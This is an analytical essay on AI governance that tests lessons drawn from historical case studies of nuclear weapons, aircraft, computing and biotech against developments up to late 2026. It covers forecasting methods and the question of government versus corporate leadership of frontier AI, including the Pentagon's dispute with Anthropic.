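# How lessons from technology case studies have fared against AI governance developments since 2017

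## The early case studies and what they led people to expect

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, institutions and informal rules that governments, companies and international bodies use to try to steer artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the early writing about it, from 2017 onwards, consisted of historical case studies. Researchers studied how governments had handled an older technology that had changed war or the economy, usually nuclear weapons, aircraft, the internet or biotechnology, and drew lessons for AI. These lessons were general claims, such as the claim that states can manage an arms race even where they cannot avoid one.

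Researchers turned to history because AI was moving fast and governments had little experience of governing it. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built to play the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, called the match a "Sputnik moment" of sorts for China, after the Soviet satellite of 1957 that spurred the United States into the space race. In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI and to build an industry worth 1 trillion renminbi, about $150 billion, by 2030. The same year Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, a remark that another CNAS report (2018) cited alongside the Chinese plan. The United States had no national AI strategy, and those who wanted one looked for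 precedents. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, argued that the country needed a strategy for AI just as it had needed one for space technology in the Cold War, according to an article that CNAS (2018) carried.

Case studies of this kind follow much the same steps. The researcher chooses the cases and describes each technology by the features likely to affect its governance, such as how much damage it can do, what it costs to make, and whether civilians also want it. The researcher then records what a government did and judges how well it served a stated goal. When several cases show the same link between a policy and a result, the researcher states that link as a lesson. Applying the lesson to AI is risky because it holds only if AI shares the features that produced the result, and in 2017 nobody could be sure which features AI would have.

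### Allen and Chan's four cases

An early and detailed example is *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which compared AI with nuclear technology, aerospace, cyber (the use of computers and networks for espionage and attack) and biotech. Greg Allen and Taniel Chan wrote it for the director of IARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for the US intelligence services, and the Belfer Center at the Harvard Kennedy School published it in July 2017.

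They chose these four because each had changed the strategy, organisation, priorities and budgets of the US national security agencies, and they argued that AI would change them at least as much. They thought commercial drones that deliver packages over long distances might give weak states and armed groups a kind of precision strike that only rich states had possessed. Hacking campaigns, which then took a great deal of skilled labour, might become largely automatic and be sold on the black market. They also expected convincing forgeries of audio and video to weaken trust across many institutions, and thought automation could bring a new industrial revolution in which population counted for less in national power.

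All four technologies in the study transformed national security. Because it includes no inventions that looked revolutionary but had little effect, the comparison can help show how to manage a transformative technology, but not whether AI is one. Allen and Chan had to argue separately that it is, based on the pace of progress in machine learning over the preceding five years.

The argument rests mainly on four features of a technology: its cost, its complexity, its balance between attack and defence, and whether it is dual-use, with both civilian and military or harmful uses. Stealth aircraft stayed expensive and difficult to build, so a country that invested early could keep its advantage for a long time. Biological weapons, by contrast, became cheaper and simpler to make.

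The US government also managed the four technologies in different ways. It built the atomic bomb in a secret state programme, the Manhattan Project, and kept nuclear technology under close public control afterwards. Private manufacturers built aircraft, with the armed forces as a large customer and public agencies setting safety rules. In computing, the government followed a pattern of seeding and harvesting, in which it funded the technology early, ceded leadership to industry and then used the results. Universities and companies did most of the work in biotechnology, and the government action that mattered for the argument was its decision to voluntarily give up the biological weapons it had been aggressively developing.

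Allen and Chan judged this record against three goals: preserving US technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and mitigating catastrophic risk. Their example of success on leadership was stealth, a targeted investment that shifted the balance between attack and defence and built a lasting lead. Supporting commerce could work against leadership. In the late 1940s Britain sold Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union, where engineers copied them for the MiG-15, which Western pilots then fought over Korea. Allen and Chan cited the sale as proof that people can die when a government overlooks a technology's dual-use nature. On catastrophic risk, they found that policymakers in all four cases faced trade-offs between safety and performance, and responded better to some risks than to others. In every case, safety improved once the government created a formal organisation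 to improve it and gave that organisation enough resources.

These case studies judged policies by American interests. A policy rated highly for preserving American leadership might look very different to policymakers in Moscow or Beijing, and its lessons are primarily for American policymakers. This matters because several of the expectations people later built on such studies concern agreements between rivals.

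### Five lessons, and what supports them

From the four cases Allen and Chan drew five lessons:

1. Radical technological change produces radical policy ideas, so governments will consider, and some will enact, measures that may be as extraordinary as those of the first nuclear decades.
2. States sometimes cannot avoid an arms race, but they can manage one.
3. A government must both promote commercial activity in a dual-use technology and restrain it.
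4. A government must set formal goals for the safety of a technology and provide adequate resources for meeting them.
5. As a technology changes, so does the national interest of the United States in it.

The evidence behind these claims is uneven. The claim about safety organisations is the best supported, since Allen and Chan found the same thing in all four cases. They used "resources" to mean money, materials, talented staff and enough authority to win fights inside the bureaucracy.

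The claim about arms races relies on the history of aircraft. In 1899 the leading powers signed a treaty at The Hague that banned aerial bombing. Simonite (2017), covering the study for *Wired*, wrote that the signatories let the ban expire after five years and that aircraft soon helped enable the slaughter of the First World War. Allen told him that some technologies are "so powerful as to be irresistible" and that militaries had reached the same conclusion about AI. In the study, Allen and Chan called outright bans on AI in national security unrealistic and set the more modest goal of managing the technology safely and effectively.

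The Hague case is weaker evidence against restraint than it looks. The ban was written for balloons, before the first aeroplane flew, and it had an end date, so the states that dropped it broke no permanent promise. The biotech case in the same study points the other way, since the United States voluntarily gave up a whole class of weapon. Allen and Chan argued that falling cost and complexity had changed the American interest, because a rich state gains little from a weapon that poor states and small groups can also make. On that reasoning, restraint depends on the features of the technology, so the prospects for restraint in military AI depend on whether a particular use is more like the bomber or the germ weapon.

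One of their 11 recommendations was that the National Security Council and the State Department study which applications of AI the United States should restrict by treaty. They also recommended that the Defense Department run war games on AI, that research agencies receive more money for basic AI research, that In-Q-Tel, the investment arm of the US intelligence community, receive more resources for working with AI companies, and that the defence and intelligence agencies each set up organisations dedicated to AI safety.

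Recommendations need to be assessed separately from lessons. A recommendation is advice about what governments should do, and ignoring it doesn't refute it. Allen and Chan's advice might still have been good if the Pentagon had never set up a safety organisation. Their claim that safety improves when governments create well-resourced bodies is a lesson, because events can contradict it.

Allen and Chan did not predict that the state would take charge of AI as it had of nuclear weapons, though they wrote about the bomb at length and readers have since taken the comparison that way. They observed that most advances in AI came from companies and universities, and that private funding far exceeded the US government's. They described the relationship between Washington and some of the leading AI research institutions as fraught with tension, but counted the size of the American digital industry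 as an enormous advantage. Their radical policies were measures that governments might take on a technology that others were building.

### The rival reading: AI as electricity

By 2018 a different comparison had gained ground. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argued that AI resembles an "enabling" technology, such as the combustion engine or electricity, more than a specific weapon. CNAS took the same view in July 2018, contrasting AI with a nuclear device and a battleship. Electricity reached nearly every part of military technology, and the changes it made possible ranged from revolutionary ones, such as radio and radar, to small ones, such as electrical detonators in place of burning fuses. On this view, the industrial revolutions are the right history to study.

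CNAS examined three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain moved early, became the leading power in Europe and kept a lead that others needed decades to close. In the second, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, several countries competed and none dominated. The third, the wave of microelectronics and computing that began in the late 1970s, helped the United States pull further ahead, though CNAS acknowledged that experts disagree about whether it counts as a revolution.

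To explain why the results differed, CNAS looked first at how easily rivals could copy an invention. French inventors developed exploding shells, but the British and others adopted them faster and used them better. Stealth technology gave the United States a lead of about a generation, partly because it had only military uses, so no foreign company had a reason to reinvent it. CNAS expected AI to follow the same pattern. Image recognition has obvious commercial value, so firms everywhere would develop it and armed forces everywhere would soon have it. Businesses have less interest in battle-management software, so it would spread more slowly.

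The other half of the explanation was organisational, since owning a technology gave a navy little advantage until it changed the way it fought. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier, but because it had the best battleships in the world, it thought of the carrier as a platform for planes that spotted targets for them. The United States and Japan saw that a carrier was a floating airfield, and within a generation the battleship had lost the dominance that, according to CNAS, it had held for 500 years.

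Applied to AI, this reasoning made companies the central actors. CNAS wrote that the key players up to then were private firms, not governments. To turn the firms' work into national power, a country would need the right data, skilled people, computing power, organisations able to adopt the technology, cooperation between the state and industry, and a willingness to act. CNAS also rejected the popular comparison with the moon race. Only two countries could compete in space in the 1960s, whereas many countries and industries were competing in AI. CNAS thought this might make the contest more intense, with a risk that countries and firms would neglect safety to be first.

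Comparing AI to electricity also affects what to expect from arms control. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) argued that there is nothing intrinsically worrying about armed forces adopting AI, any more than about their adopting computers or electricity. It held that concern should fall on particular uses, such as AI in nuclear operations or lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. By this analogy, a treaty could more plausibly cover a particular use of AI than AI as a whole, since nobody would try to negotiate a treaty against electricity.

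The two readings were closer than their metaphors suggest. Allen was a fellow at CNAS when his study with Chan came out. He and Chan had included computing, a technology at least as general as the combustion engine, among their four cases, and both studies described private firms as leading the field. The studies differ on how much the history of controlling weapons can teach about AI. Allen and Chan thought it could teach a good deal. If CNAS was right, the experience of treaties, inspections and guarded stockpiles applies only to some uses of AI, and most of what matters happens in markets and in the slow work of getting large organisations to change.

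The weakness of the electricity reading is that few predictions follow from it. Three industrial revolutions had three different effects on the balance of power, and the factors that CNAS used to explain them are easier to identify afterwards than before. The reading did include one observation that neither metaphor would have suggested, which was that training an AI system took large amounts of specialised computing hardware, but a trained system was software that others could copy and run with far less. Controlling an AI system might therefore be feasible while someone is building it but much harder once it exists.

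Both readings date from a time when the AI being discussed was mostly narrow. Horowitz expressly limited the argument to systems built for constrained tasks, such as AlphaGo or the version of IBM's Watson that played the quiz game *Jeopardy!*. Most of the later debate concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The conclusions of a 2018 study may therefore be correct for narrow AI but wrong for frontier AI.

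### The studies that followed

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense* (De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs, 2017), published the same year as Allen and Chan's study, examined what AI meant for small and medium-sized armed forces. It was part of a programme with funding from the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Matthijs Maas later wrote one of the studies that shaped the nuclear comparison. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. The following summaries are based on her review.

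In 2019, Maas asked what nuclear arms control could teach about military AI. He argued that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but that it could well include an arms race in military applications. Like others who studied the question, he saw that a broad ban on software would be hard to impose and verify. Where formal verification fails, the nuclear record still offers lessons about norms, openness between rivals, confidence-building measures, and international communities of experts.

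Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied serious proposals, made between 1944 and 1951, for states to hand the most dangerous nuclear activities to an international organisation. The best known, the Baruch Plan, went before the United Nations and failed. Zaidi and Dafoe blamed the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. But they found it encouraging that, for a few years, ideas that would normally have seemed naive received real attention. Hatz cites Allen and Chan for the same point, that a transformative technology can open a brief window for ambitious plans, most of which come to nothing.

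In 2022, Ord studied secrecy in the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies had penetrated the project, and Ord concluded that even security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, would not keep an AI project's key ideas from rivals for long. A leading team therefore couldn't count on a long head start, and it would be a mistake to put off AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives. The argument matters for any plan for a secret state project, since secrecy would be much of its purpose. In 2024, Vermeer returned to the comparison of AI with earlier technologies and warned against overstating the conclusions.

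Zaidi and Dafoe's study and Ord's each examine one episode closely, whereas Allen and Chan's covers four cases in less detail. Studying one episode gives far more detail about why things happened but cannot show whether they would happen again, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledged about their own case. Allen and Chan's study allows comparison between cases but can be criticized for explaining less about why things happened in each.

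### Six expectations

To compare this literature with events, we have to state what each lesson would lead us to expect in AI governance, specifically enough that events could contradict it. Six such expectations cover most of what people took from the case studies, though we need to be careful about who held some of them.

Government leadership is the clearest example. People who took the Manhattan Project or the space programme as a model expected the state to end up running any technology that mattered enough to national survival. The same expectation lies behind a 2024 proposal, cited by Hatz, for a government-led AI effort like the Manhattan Project. The proposal itself is a recommendation, though, and its supporters may have feared that the state would otherwise not get involved.

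Many writers have proposed an international agency for AI modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear activities, but most analysts in Hatz's review stress the limits of that model. Researchers who studied the Baruch Plan expected ambitious proposals for international control to get a hearing but then fail if rivals saw them as an attempt to lock in one country's lead.

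Input control means governing a technology through something scarce that it needs. For nuclear weapons this is fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Sastry and colleagues argued in 2024 that advanced chips could play a similar role for AI, because they are physical objects that come from a concentrated supply chain. They borrowed the logic of nuclear controls without claiming an exact match. Chips give off no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and the release of a trained model has no nuclear equivalent.

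The expectation about norms came from the habit of openness between nuclear rivals, which Maas drew on, and from diplomacy over how states should behave in cyberspace, where the technology, like AI, was made of software and hard to inspect. A non-binding norm is a publicly stated standard of conduct with no legal force, and a confidence-building measure is a step, such as a hotline, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals.

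| Expectation | What events should show | Source | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government leadership | Governments, and not companies, direct the development of frontier AI | Advocates of a Manhattan-style project, cited by Hatz; Allen and Chan did not hold it | The Manhattan Project; the US aerospace and space programmes |
| Arms control | Armed forces adopt AI widely despite calls for a ban, and states at most manage the competition or limit particular uses | Allen and Chan; Maas, in Hatz's account | The 1899 ban on aerial bombing; nuclear arms control |
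| International control | Ambitious plans for an international body get a serious hearing, then fail where rivals see them as locking in one country's lead | Zaidi and Dafoe, and other studies of the Baruch Plan, in Hatz's account | The Baruch Plan; the IAEA |
| Input control | States that control the supply of advanced chips can limit who builds frontier AI | Sastry and colleagues, in Hatz's account | Controls on fissile material |
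| Norm building | States that cannot verify a treaty agree on non-binding norms and confidence-building measures | Maas, in Hatz's account | Openness between nuclear rivals; cyber diplomacy |
| Safety bodies | Safety improves where governments create formal AI safety organisations and give them staff, money and authority | Allen and Chan | Safety organisations in the nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotech cases |

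## How to judge whether a lesson held

These six expectations are hard to compare with events because researchers rarely wrote their lessons as predictions. For example, in the summary that the Belfer Center published, Allen and Chan's second lesson, on arms races, combines an account of the 1899 treaty on aerial bombing with the judgement that "preventing expanded military use of AI is likely impossible" and a call to manage the technology safely.

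The account of the treaty describes the past, so historians can check it against the archives. The judgement about military use is an expectation that only events can settle. The call for safe management is a recommendation, which readers can assess by asking whether following it would serve its goal. Any of these can be wrong while the others are right. Allen and Chan could have misread why the ban lapsed and still be right that armed forces will adopt AI. They could also be right about the history but wrong about AI, because software differs from bombers in some way that matters.

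Some lessons include no expectation. Allen and Chan's fourth lesson, on safety organisations, contains only a finding about their four cases and advice that the United States consider creating such organisations for AI. The expectation about safety bodies in the table, that they would make AI safer, is an inference from that advice.

Such gaps are probably common in this literature. Hatz's review included only works that made explicit recommendations, but the 43 it covered may not all make claims that events could contradict.

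### What analogies are for

Some uses of history were not meant as forecasts. Hatz found that AI researchers draw on nuclear history for vocabulary and warnings, and to justify discussing bold proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, adapted the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which rivals deter one another from seeking dominance because each can attack the other's AI infrastructure. Events can test the expectation that this threat would deter a government, but not the phrase itself, which only describes a situation.

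Political scientists found a similar mixture in foreign policy. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong argued that comparisons with Korea, Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu helped American officials define the problem and weigh their options when deciding to fight in Vietnam. According to *Analogies and Metaphors and Foreign Policy Decision Making*, a survey of later research, analogies are intrinsic to how policymakers think and are more than "cheap talk". The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* quotes Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, calling historical reasoning "the dominant mental methodology of real policymakers". It also notes that officials seldom get their analogies from study. John F. Kennedy was an exception during the Cuban missile crisis, when he drew on Barbara Tuchman's history of the outbreak of the First World War.

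The popularity of an analogy is poor evidence that it is right. Donato (2024) argues in *A Framework for Foresight* that policymakers use history to support their positions rather than to learn from it.

In *Thinking in Time* (1986), Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, who taught officials at Harvard how to use history, advised decision-makers to list the likenesses and differences between a past case and the present one. They also recommended asking what new facts, arriving by when, would change your mind. A doctor, Russell Alexander, had put that question to colleagues planning mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. If we answer the same question for a lesson about AI, we can check whether the lesson held.

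### A test with four verdicts

The test has four steps:

1. Take the lesson in its original wording, with its date.
2. Write down what we should see if the lesson is right and what would contradict it, before checking the record.
3. Find out what had happened by early December 2026.
4. Give a verdict.

An expectation held if the events it required happened and nothing it ruled out did. It failed if something it ruled out happened, or if the required events did not happen in the time allowed. It "held in part" if at least one of its separate claims held and another failed, and the verdict has to name which. It is "not yet tested" if the conditions for it have not arisen or its time has not run out.

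Most of these lessons have no deadline, but the precedent behind a lesson can suggest how long to wait before judging it. The powers that banned aerial bombing in 1899 were fighting an air war fifteen years later, so a similar ban on a military use of AI would need to last more than fifteen years before anyone could say it had outlasted its precedent.

Researchers who study forecasting have more exact methods. The best-known work is by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, whose *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported on a project that ran for almost 20 years. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock gave experts questions with three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose, retain or strengthen its position at the next election. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each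 was, and Tetlock could then compare the points with what happened.

The Brier score is a common measure for this kind of comparison. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

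In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) reported a Brier score of 0.22 for his own predictions about AI, slightly better than chance. He did best in areas he knew well and where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few enthusiastic experts. Allen and Chan attached no probabilities to the lessons they published in 2017, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. A verdict in words is less precise, but their wording allows nothing more exact.

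Nobody appears to have published a scorecard for the lessons of AI case studies. The nearest equivalent is the annual State of AI Report, which ends each edition with roughly ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next. The report words each prediction so that readers can check it, never edits the wording afterwards, and gives a reason for every grade. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

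In an analysis of the predictions up to 2024, those about industry scored 75% and those about geopolitics 38%, with half credit for partial hits. Only four predictions were about geopolitics, so the gap may be chance, but it would not be surprising if governments were harder to predict than companies.

The State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* grades the report's own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of partial hits. The same caution applies to lessons judged to have "held in part". Of the ten predictions from 2025, two were hits and five were partial hits, so the success rate is 20% if partial hits get no credit and 45% if they get half. A mixed verdict is useful when it comes with a clear explanation. For example, the prediction about American opposition to data centres was graded partial because the opposition did become a campaign issue, but the prediction had also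 included an effect on the results of the 2026 elections.

### The first lesson, word by word

Allen and Chan headed their first lesson "Radical technological change begets radical government policy ideas". They expected governments everywhere to consider extraordinary measures and wrote that "some will enact" them. These measures, they added, would "perhaps" be as radical as the ones that states weighed early in the nuclear age.

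The claim that governments will consider such measures is almost impossible to refute. A government considers a measure when a minister mentions it in a speech, a committee holds a hearing, or an official writes a memo that nobody acts on. With nearly 200 governments and no deadline, one of them was bound to do so. The heading is an even weaker claim, because it is only about ideas. The comparison with nuclear weapons adds nothing testable, because Allen and Chan qualified it with "perhaps".

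The claim that some governments will enact extraordinary measures is different, because it could turn out to be false. To test it, we need to define "extraordinary", and we can base the definition on the nuclear case. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended private ownership of fissile material, put the technology under a new federal commission and sharply restricted what the country could share, even with its allies. By that standard, an AI measure is extraordinary if it is binding and in force, and removes a freedom that firms normally have over a civilian technology in peacetime, such as the freedom to own, develop or export it.

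By that standard the European Union's AI Act would not count because, as Hatz notes, it builds on product safety law. American limits on the sale of advanced chips are a borderline case, because states have long restricted exports of military goods. "Some" must mean at least two governments.

December 2026 is a reasonable deadline. It falls more than nine years after Allen and Chan's 2017 study, whereas Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act within a year of the bombing of Hiroshima. If no government had enacted such a measure by then, it would be fair to say that this part of the lesson had failed. Counting from 2017 is closer to what Allen and Chan wrote, because they did not make their claim depend on a disaster. A defender could still reply that the lesson is untested because AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and several of the writers in Hatz's review do contrast the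 disagreement about AI's risks with the reaction to the bomb.

Events can therefore contradict only the claim about enactment. If governments had discussed radical measures, such as an international agency for AI, without enacting them, a reader judging the lesson as a whole would probably say that it had held, and would credit the study with a prediction that could hardly have been false.

### Five traps

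The most common trap is vagueness. The claim that governments will consider radical measures is vague, and so is Allen and Chan's statement that arms races "can be managed". If rivals reached no agreement, someone could still argue that they could have reached one. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), who used 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to study the value of precision, observed that scholars, practitioners and pundits often prefer to leave their uncertainty vague.

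Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, had the same problem assessing old forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Many were too imprecise to judge. Even for the precise ones, the information needed to check them could be hard to find, forecasters had rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with. A vague lesson can be reworded so that events could contradict it. For example, a lesson about arms races could be worded so that a ban on military AI that the leading powers signed and obeyed would contradict it.

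A lesson can also be so safe that it needed no case study. Allen and Chan's third lesson is that a government must both promote and restrain commercial activity in a dual-use technology. Governments do both with cars, medicines and banks, and few people in 2017 would have predicted anything else for AI. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock recalled a colleague's remark that the average political expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times* in a forecasting contest, and said political scientists had struggled to beat that benchmark ever since. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the experts in Tetlock's project forecast badly, but other people did worse and simple algorithms did better.

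The attentive newspaper reader is a good standard for lessons too. If such a reader would have said the same thing in 2017, the lesson may have held, but the history added little. Hatz reports that Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined features of arms races and patent races in a model and found that spending on safety can increase risk, because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. That claim would pass more easily, since few newspaper readers would have guessed it.

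Hindsight creates a different problem, because it affects which lessons people choose to score. Besides its five lessons and 11 recommendations, Allen and Chan's study contains forecasts about drones, hacking, forged video and the balance of power. An admirer writing in 2026 could quote the forecast that forgeries would become cheap and convincing, while a critic could quote the one that small countries with a significant edge in AI would "punch far above their weight". Both quotations would be accurate, but neither would measure how good the study was. Settling the list before judging anything on it, then reporting a verdict on every item, only partly solves the problem here. Anyone who draws up a list in 2026 already knows a good deal about what happened, and this applies to the six expectations in the table too.

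Warnings are hard to judge because people may act on them and prevent what they predicted. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might acquire nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968 with American and Soviet support, and the spread of the weapons slowed. *US Nuclear Forces*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, concludes that the world Kennedy feared had not materialised by the end of the Cold War, although India had exploded a nuclear device and Israel was widely believed to have a large stockpile. Kennedy's number was wrong perhaps partly because governments acted on the fear behind it.

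The forecast may also have been wrong from the start. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) surveyed forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the beginning of the Cold War. It found that they were inaccurate throughout, mostly because they were too pessimistic, and forecasters working after 1968 already knew about the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pelopidas (2011) argued that American experts and policymakers shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of the nuclear past and future that limited the policies they could imagine. If he is right, many of the forecasts may have owed more to a shared assumption than to evidence about particular countries.

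To tell a heeded warning from a false one, we need evidence that officials acted because of it, and ideally a comparable case in which nobody acted. Likewise, if governments create AI safety bodies and no disaster follows, that alone would not show whether the bodies worked or the danger was imaginary.

Finally, it is possible to judge too early. In 2018 the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip makers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. The report marked this prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Other predictions are too far ahead to judge yet, including most of those by the futurist Jacque Fresco, according to Luu's *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*.

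Allowing a lesson more time can become an excuse for its failure. "Off on timing" is one of the defences Tetlock catalogued among experts whose forecasts had failed, along with the close call and bad luck, according to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm. The State of AI writers had predicted an event within a year and accepted the miss. A lesson with no date should get as long as its precedent took, counted from the lesson's publication. Until that time has passed, the verdict is "not yet tested", even if the early signs are good.

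## Government leadership of AI, on the model of the bomb and the aircraft

People who expected governments to direct frontier AI had a strong precedent. The US Army took over the atomic bomb project in 1942, less than four years after chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission. At its peak the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people, and by the end of the war it had cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money. From 1940 to 1996, nuclear weapons accounted for about 11% of US federal spending.

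Companies did much of the work on the atomic bomb. The chemical firm Du Pont built the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for a fee of one dollar on top of its costs. But the government owned the plant and the plutonium, and Du Pont had no say in what happened to either. A government can therefore lead a technology that private firms build.

Aircraft offered a looser model, in which the government shaped a private industry by being its main customer for much of the twentieth century. Boeing, for example, paid for the prototype behind its first jet airliner, the 707, and counted on the Air Force to buy a tanker based on the same aircraft, which it did.

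The argument for expecting governments to lead AI in the same way rests on security and cost. If AI could decide a war, a government would be unlikely to leave it to a company, and a company would struggle to protect it from a foreign intelligence service. If the cost of building frontier models kept rising, private money might also run out.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made perhaps the best-known forecast of government-led AI in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He thought no start-up could handle AI far more capable than people, and that the laboratories' security was too weak to keep their secrets from China. In his view, the government might work with the companies as the Pentagon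 works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or set up a joint venture, and would not have to nationalise them.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged it to set up and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The commission proposed long-term contracts for leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, an arrangement closer to the government's dealings with the aircraft industry than to Los Alamos. A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House also compared to the Manhattan Project. Under it, the Department of Energy is to combine its laboratories' supercomputers and data into a platform that uses AI to speed up scientific research, while frontier models stay with the companies.

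Several critics in Hatz's review objected to the comparison from the start, arguing that non-state actors play a much larger part in AI research than they did in nuclear research. The history of computing, which Allen and Chan also studied, fits this point better. The Pentagon's research agency funded the ARPANET, which grew into the internet, and much early work on AI before companies took over. If AI followed the same pattern, companies would own the frontier models and governments would have to buy access to them.

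### Leadership in four parts

"Leadership" is too vague to test, because governments fund research, buy products and write rules in many industries that nobody thinks they lead. Four narrower questions are easier to answer: who pays for frontier AI, who owns the models, who decides on access and release, and who is the main customer.

The government leads on funding if it pays more than half the cost of development, and on ownership if it owns the leading models or the organisations that build them. It leads on access if officials can withdraw a model and companies need their permission before releasing one. It is the main customer if it buys more than businesses and the public do. The precedents differ on these measures.

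| | The bomb | Aircraft | Computing and the internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The government | The armed forces and manufacturers | The government at first, then companies |
| Who owned the technology | The government | Manufacturers | Companies |
| Who decided on access | The government, by law | The government, through safety certificates and export licences | Mostly companies |
| Who was the main customer | The government | The armed forces for much of the century, with airlines growing in importance | The government at first, then businesses and the public |

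### Money and ownership

In 2015 the US government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research. The published federal total has since grown to a few billion dollars a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results.

These figures measure different things. The federal one is a research budget and leaves out classified work. The companies' figure covers buildings, chips and power equipment, some of which will serve customers who don't use AI. But no reasonable correction for these differences closes the gap. If federal research spending had grown a hundredfold since 2015, it would still be $110 billion, less than a sixth of what the four companies planned. A secret programme would need a budget of the same order as the whole defence budget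 to match them.

The comparison also weakens the argument that AI needs government leadership because of its cost. The Manhattan Project's scale was a reason for the state to run it, but by 2026 private firms could raise sums that would once have required a wartime government. The four companies planned to spend about twenty times the project's inflation-adjusted cost in one year.

Investors were still willing to provide more than the Pentagon. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, which called it the largest sum any listing had raised. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, about one four-hundredth as much.

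Companies also own the frontier models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build the leading American ones, and no state runs any of the three. Gulf sovereign wealth funds hold minority stakes in some AI companies, but these stakes do not give their governments control of the research.

The expectation of government leadership therefore failed on money and ownership, and it had enough time to come true. The Army took over the bomb project less than four years after the discovery of fission, and more than nine years have passed since Allen and Chan's study. Aschenbrenner's forecast is a separate case because he gave a date, and it can't be tested until the end of 2028.

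### The Pentagon as a customer

In 2017 Allen and Chan had good reason to call the relationship between Washington and some of the leading AI laboratories fraught with tension. When Google bought DeepMind, the London laboratory that later built AlphaGo, in 2014, DeepMind's founders insisted that armed forces should not use its technology. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out work on weapons, and on surveillance that violated international norms.

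In February 2025 Google dropped those exclusions. That July the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. At that point the claim about tension might have seemed out of date.

The Pentagon then quarreled with Anthropic, which had gone further into military work than its rivals. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful use". According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon held that vendors should not dictate how it conducts operations once it has acquired their technology.

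Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed compelling Anthropic to provide its technology under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry for national defence. Within days, on 27 February 2026, he and Trump instead announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

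The two steps are hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as essential to the armed forces and the second treated it as a danger to them. The armed forces were also slow to stop using it. In late March, The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cited a *Washington Post* report that the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

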